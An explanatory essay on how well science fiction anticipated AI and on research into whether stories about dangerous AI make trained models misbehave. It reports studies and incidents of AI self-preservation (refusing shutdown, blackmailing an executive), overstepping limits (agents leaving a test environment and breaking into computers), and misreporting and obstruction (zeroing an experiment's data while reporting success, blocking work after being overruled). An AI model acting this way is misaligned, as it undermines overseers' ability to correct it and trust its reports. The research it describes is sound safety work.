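A more useful comparison for *AI 2027* is with people who forecast the same year without telling a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of such forecasts. Respondents expected AI to score 88 per cent on the same coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* also overestimated the coding score and underestimated revenue. Its revenue error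 was much smaller, although it was predicting one company's revenue and not the total. This limited evidence gives no clear sign that telling a story made the forecast less accurate.

### What the novels missed, and what looks familiar

Most fictional AIs are built by a brilliant designer or become conscious by accident. Developers made the chatbots of the 2020s by training programs to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, and then to follow instructions. Hardly any novelist imagined this method, which produced chatbots that could console a widow or write a passable sonnet before they could reliably get a date right or do long multiplication.

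Fiction usually portrayed machines as reliable but not fluent, whereas real systems became fluent first and have since become far more reliable. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, calculates instantly but struggles with jokes and can barely manage a contraction. For decades, readers could recognise a machine by its stiff speech.

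A few stories partly anticipated chatbots. In Stanisław Lem's "Trurl's Electronic Bard" (1965), an inventor who wants to build a poet first reads twelve thousand tons of verse. He concludes that a civilisation programs its poets' minds, so he simulates history from the beginning. The aliens in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* pick up English from intercepted signals without understanding it, which is even closer to how critics describe chatbots.

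Writers also failed to anticipate that AI would reach its users as a subscription service from several companies at once. D. F. Jones and James Cameron put their machines in charge of missiles. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes a closer match in Frederik Pohl's *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialised in 1965 and 1966. Its characters carry a "joymaker" that serves as a telephone, credit card, reference library and full-time secretary.

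The events of July 2026 look much more like the old stories. OpenAI and METR reported that AI agents in a security test had coordinated with one another, left their test environment and broken into outside computers. Similarly, two defence machines join forces in *Colossus*, and Wintermute gets round its restrictions in *Neuromancer*.

But Colossus allies with a foreign rival and then gives orders to the human race, while these agents all came from one company, were trying to deal with a test, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down. Wintermute wants to become something else, and the agents aren't known to have had any comparable aim. The resemblance is strongest when the events are described vaguely, and the general prediction that machines will act together in ways their makers didn't want was already in *R.U.R.* in 1920.

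### Did Vinge describe working with language models?

Some people who reread Vinge's Zones of Thought novels in 2026 found parallels to language models throughout. Their main evidence is Focus, the infection in *A Deepness in the Sky* that turns people into obsessive specialists. The Focused translate, analyse data, write programs and answer when someone talks to them. They can also go badly wrong. The translators who study the Spiders, an alien species, make them sound so homely that it is easy to forget they aren't human.

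The Focused in Vernor Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* sometimes resemble a chatbot from the user's point of view, but they are a poor likeness of the technology. Each of them has a single subject, whereas one chatbot can discuss tax law and then write a birthday poem. Nobody can copy a Focused translator a thousand times, and her skill comes from being an ordinary adult expert infected with a virus, not from training on text. The resemblance is mostly that both provide skilled human work without the other qualities of a person.

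Vinge's *The Children of the Sky* (2011) is a better example of fiction anticipating real AI. Its children grew up with "thinking tools" of nearly superhuman ability, but they are stranded on a planet where their ship's computer is hardly better than one of ours was in about 2022. They think writing a program by hand is for infants and idiots. They can't see why finding a cure for a disease should need slow experiments, and some of them rebel, largely to get their tools back. Programmers who now leave most of their coding to AI may find this uncomfortably familiar. But Vinge didn't need to foresee language models to write it, because teachers had been complaining about pocket calculators for more than thirty years.

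Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in about 2025. Its characters see computer displays through contact lenses and wear computers in their clothes, which hardly anyone did in 2025. In the novel, a company also shreds a university library to digitise the books. In June 2025 an American judge described in a copyright ruling how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut them up, scanned them and thrown away the paper. Judging Vinge's foresight by only one of these examples would be misleading.

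### Selection and hindsight

Given enough stories, some will match real events by luck. Suppose that writers have published 5,000 stories about thinking machines, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of closely resembling a particular event, such as the break-in of July 2026. On average, five will match, and the chance of at least one match is more than 99 per cent. Finding a matching story afterwards is therefore almost no evidence that its author knew anything.

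Science fiction's failed predictions are forgotten because nobody has a reason to look for them. Big Issue describes Asimov's story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would conquer the mountain and appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit. Asimov himself told people about the mistake. Otherwise it would probably be as forgotten as the death rays of the 1930s, which enthusiasts now like to count as predictions of lasers.

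Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a passage. Luu checked an interview that admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller believe predicted Bitcoin, and found that Fuller was describing an accounting system in which wealth can't be lost because energy is conserved. Bitcoin takes energy to produce but has almost none of the other properties he described.

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their answers, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. If people misremember their own forecasts in this way, they are unlikely to judge a novel's predictions more strictly.

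### A fairer test

The cure for both problems is to fix the sample and the scoring rule before looking at the answers. Nobody can now forget what AI did in 2025 and 2026, so the best version would ask about a year that hasn't happened yet. It might go like this:

1. List every novel nominated for a major science fiction award between 1960 and 2020 in which a thinking machine matters to the plot, and draw 60 of them at random. Fame as a prophecy gets no book in.
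2. Write twenty yes-or-no questions about AI in 2031, such as whether the most capable systems will refuse to be switched off, or whether ordinary people will be able to own one. The people who write the questions should not know which novels are in the sample.
3. Have two readers record each novel's answer separately, or "doesn't say". They publish the list at once and may not revise it.
4. Decide in advance how to treat vagueness and lateness. A passage that could not turn out false gets no marks.
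5. Ask AI researchers and members of the public the same questions, and score everyone in 2031.

When a book gives a date, any delay should be judged against how far ahead the prediction was made. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu's grading, compares two people making predictions in 1960. One expects something unlikely in 2010, and it happens in 2011. The other expects something in 1965 that still hasn't happened. Luu's strict grading fails both. As a share of the forecast's length, however, the first person's error was 2 per cent (one year in fifty), while the second's had already reached 900 per cent by 2010 (forty-five years on a five-year forecast).

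The comparison in step 5 matters as much as the score, because 55 per cent for the novels would be unimpressive if the public got 60.

A score could also be due to chance. Sixty novels that each answer ten questions give 600 answers. If those answers were independent, coin-flipping would usually score between about 46 and 54 per cent, so 55 would fall just outside that range. But novelists copy each other. If the 600 answers carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the range widens to between about 40 and 60 per cent, and a score of 55 could easily be luck. A larger sample would help, but not if the extra books all imitate the same novel.

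Even perfect scoring might not distinguish prediction from influence, because the systems people judge in 2031 will probably have learned from these novels or from discussions of them. If one behaves like HAL, Arthur C. Clarke may have foreseen the behaviour, or the system may have learned it from his work.

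## Do stories about dangerous AI affect the systems trained on them?

Chatbots first learn to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. This text includes novels and film plots as well as news, research papers and arguments about AI. In the second stage, *post-training*, the company trains the model on sample conversations and rewards the answers it prefers, until the model follows instructions and reliably writes as a helpful assistant would. Researchers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the size of a model in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

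Before post-training begins, the model has picked up a good deal about how AIs are supposed to behave. Suppose a document begins with an AI learning that its operators will switch it off at five o'clock. If 70 per cent of similar passages in the training text go on to describe an AI that resists, a perfect predictor would have the AI resist about 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the predictor itself had any wish to survive. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes chatbots as playing the many parts found in their training text, including the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself. Post-training should settle which part the model plays, but no company can write a sample conversation for every situation.

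*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traced one model's answer fairly directly to a novel. When asked to consent to a shutdown, the model, which had 52 billion parameters, replied that it did not consent and that it enjoyed "living and learning". The paper estimated which training passages had done most to make that reply likely. The first one listed is a scene from Clarke's *2010* in which HAL, counting down to a rocket burn, tells its designer that it enjoys working with human beings. But this is an estimate for a single reply, and HAL lets the burn go ahead, so the model may have picked up HAL's way of talking and not the plot.

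### Turner's hypothesis

*Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that AI systems behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, called on AI companies to test for it and to act quickly if the tests came out positive. He was at least as worried about blog posts predicting that powerful AIs will have bad goals as about novels, so the people who write most carefully about the danger might be adding to it.

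Turner noticed that the misconduct researchers find in real models looks suspiciously like what earlier writers predicted. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives three possible reasons: the writers were right, researchers find only what they look for, or the writing caused the behaviour. Turner told the magazine that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

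Anthropic has reported a case that fits the third explanation. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own studies, probably because transcripts from that study had got into the training text. However, those transcripts were research material, not published fiction.

### Four models that differ only in what they read

The first controlled test came from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the text contained about AI:

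- The *unfiltered* model got ordinary web text.
- The *filtered* model got the same text after a program had removed documents that mentioned AI, or that spoke badly of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. This took out 9.3 per cent of the main collection, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- The *bad-examples* model got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of new documents in which AIs choose to do the wrong thing.
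- The *good-examples* model got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent in which AIs face similar choices and do the right thing.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million new documents, which took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options, one misaligned but useful to an AI with almost any goal. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude wrote that scenario from a passage in *AI 2027*. The new documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

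The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. In the "after" columns, the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Covered questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Covered questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
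| Good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Removing text about AI also helped, but much less. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the questions they covered and made no difference on the others.

A model guessing between two options would choose misconduct 50 per cent of the time, so the bad-examples model's 51 per cent doesn't show that it favoured misconduct. Tice and colleagues found better evidence of harm when they put the bad documents into a short final stretch of pretraining instead of spreading them throughout. The rate then rose to about 74 per cent on the covered questions and 68 per cent on the held-out ones.

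The strangest result came after all four models had gone through the same post-training. The one given the bad examples then made misaligned choices 21 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of misconduct represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the model that got its bad documents at the end stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 43 per cent. The researchers could train each model only once, so some of the odder differences might not replicate.

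The test is also very different from real conduct, since choosing option A or B in a paragraph-long dilemma requires no planning or tools. These models are far too weak for a more realistic test. The held-out questions came from the same kind of AI safety writing as the others, so they test fairly limited generalisation. OLMo-2, a public model of similar size that never received the good-examples documents, made the misaligned choice about 8 per cent of the time after its developers' own post-training. Good examples in pretraining clearly helped in this experiment, but a model can apparently reach a similar score without them.

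### The blackmail test and Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's evidence comes from much more capable models in a more elaborate test. An AI with access to a fictional company's email system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the AI few other options, and Anthropic says it has not seen a model blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

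In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour. Anthropic's post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have generalised from some other part of the training, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI acting on its own with tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts the way pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act.

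In a test where the AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This makes sense if post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves but had taught it less about how AIs in general behave. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

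Next they tried to change the expectations themselves. They had a model write stories about superintelligent AIs that act according to Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything similar.

A larger experiment combined documents about the constitution with more stories, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. About 12,000 of the stories, roughly 30 million tokens, showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and they accept that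 any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

Their most efficient data was a set of invented conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. The set contained no stories, and no AI in the conversations is in danger or has to act. Training on 3 million tokens of this material cut the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including one for blackmail, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training on 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI simply declines to misbehave, in situations very like the tests, only cut it to 15 per cent. Examples that also gave the AI's reasons cut it to about 3 per cent. Explaining why an action is wrong seems to matter more than putting the explanation in a story, though stories can also explain, because a narrator can describe what a character is thinking.

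The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. Anthropic didn't do this with later models. It had found that Sonnet 4.5, which had the same training as Haiku 4.5, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successors.

### What nobody has isolated

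Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. The Next Web dropped that qualifier in its headline, which said Claude had learned to blackmail from stories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) kept "most likely" in its text but not its headline. Anthropic had also given a broader explanation, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include research papers, news articles and jokes on Reddit.

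The measurements support the broad version better than the narrow one. Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of adding positive stories about AI without removing any negative ones, so their results don't show that negative stories caused the original problem. Tice and colleagues did remove text, but they removed nearly everything about AI at once, from novels such as *Neuromancer* to business news, so their results don't isolate the effect of fiction.

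To isolate the effect of science fiction, researchers would need to train at least three sets of models, one without fiction about AI, one without an equal amount of factual writing about AI, and one without an equal amount of randomly chosen text. If only the first set behaved better, the fiction would be the likely cause. Each of Tice's runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so this would be expensive even for small models. The basic design is feasible, though. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two small language models, each trained on 2 billion words, to find out what novels contribute. Fiction improved the model's grasp of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles, but the study didn't test how the models behaved. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026), which is about the narrative patterns that models inherit, describes separating the influence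 of storytelling from that of everything else in training as a substantial challenge.

Some explanations of the blackmail also don't involve stories. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) takes its title from Clarke's diagnosis of HAL and describes a similar conflict in real training. Companies reward a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, and the paper links this conflict to coercive behaviour under threat.

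The simplest rival explanation is instrumental convergence. A model in the blackmail test whose instructions were to serve American interests reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". That inference is sound, and an AI that had never read about HAL could make it. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article similarly argued that AIs in fiction resist shutdown because resistance is reasonable from their point of view. But the model also learned to reason from human text, and someone following the plot of a thriller would write much the same sentence, so we can't tell from the transcript whether the model was reasoning from its goal or following a familiar plot.

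### How durable the effect is

Some of the strongest scepticism comes from the AI Futures Project, which has an interest in the answer. Readers had told the team that its story *AI 2027* might help to cause the disaster it describes. The team's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant that Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator, even though the Terminator appears often in its pretraining text. The team also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

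This argument is good for situations that post-training covers, but weaker for others. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining when a situation is far enough from those covered by post-training. Kutasov and colleagues describe exactly this kind of gap.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily later training overrides such documents. The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens about an invented profession, dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships according to a fair-minded charter. They then gave each model 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model they studied most followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of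 the examples replaced by ones that favoured saving money, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, this second model still endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

They also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the worked examples. Documents about the charter raised obedience to those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in one model, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

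Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence doesn't show that this kind of training can solve the hard problems of alignment, though they admit that companies may do it differently. Their result counts against Anthropic's hopes, but it should also reassure anyone who worries about the effect of science fiction on AI. If 164 examples can undo the effect of training on 190 million tokens about a charter, a modest amount of good post-training may undo much of the effect of stories about dangerous AI, at least in the situations it covers.

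Stories can have a large effect on a model when they are added late in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. None of the stories included an AI. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with users who became rude, and in none with users who stayed polite.

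The model was also more likely to pick up a habit from a helpful, polite character than from a dismissive one. If this also holds for published fiction, the most worrying villains are those that resemble a chatbot. HAL, which is courteous and good at its job, would be a worse influence than Skynet, which hardly speaks. But the researchers used synthetic stories with almost no plot and added them at the end of training, so the comparison with a novel in the pretraining text is only a guess.

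### Failures in the summer of 2026

Misconduct has continued despite better scores on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures in simulated workplaces, using models from six companies. In one simulation, an AI working in a laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, and its managers have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

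Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model since Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a payment to himself.

These figures don't estimate how often such things happen in real offices, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and partly tailored them to particular models. In addition, 12 of Gemini's 20 runs included a statement that it might be in a test. Some of the failures fit the story hypothesis better than others. An AI that sabotages an experiment to protect other AIs could come from a novel, but helping a dishonest boss with his paperwork looks more like ordinary obedience.

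### Should people write kinder stories?

The AI Futures Project says, half seriously, that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news, because it could be fixed by giving an AI "one million stories" of AIs behaving well. Some people are already trying this. Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house", and Tice and colleagues thank a group called Hyperstition for supplying hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI.

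The main arguments for doing this are that nobody has to remove stories about dangerous AI from the internet, and that the good documents in Tice's experiment lowered the models' scores on general tests of ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Anthropic's results also suggest that the stories don't have to cover every kind of misconduct.

The main evidence against such an effect comes from Tice and colleagues, who also tested fiction. They added an AI companion to more than 5,000 public-domain works, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, steadfast AI, and separately tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being of another kind. Both sets did much worse than the short documents about AIs facing hard choices. Most of a novel is about scenery and other people, and the AI in *Huckleberry Finn* never has to decide whether to deceive its developers. The short documents were also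 much closer to the test questions, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the fiction.

The documents that worked often show an AI considering the wrong option and rejecting it. A useful story may therefore need a real temptation, which would also keep it from being dull.

The effect of these stories depends heavily on who adds them to training, and when. In Tice's experiment, 1 per cent of the training text was about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to some 42,000 novels of 100,000 words (roughly 130,000 tokens each). The largest companies train on far more text, so one novelist's choice between a kind machine and a cruel one will make almost no difference. Anthropic's first experiment used only 14 million tokens, about a hundred novels' worth, but they had a clear effect because Anthropic chose when to use them.

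Companies can also deal with the grim stories directly, without needing novelists to write more hopeful ones. They can filter the stories out, label them as bad examples during training so that the model learns to tell them from good ones, or use them as tests, as Sermanet and colleagues did.

The AI Futures Project's last objection applies to stories about kind AI as much as to stories about cruel AI. The team thinks a company has already failed if it is about to switch on a superintelligence whose good behaviour depends on the mix of stories in its pretraining. Anthropic itself describes its stories and documents as only part of what alignment would take.
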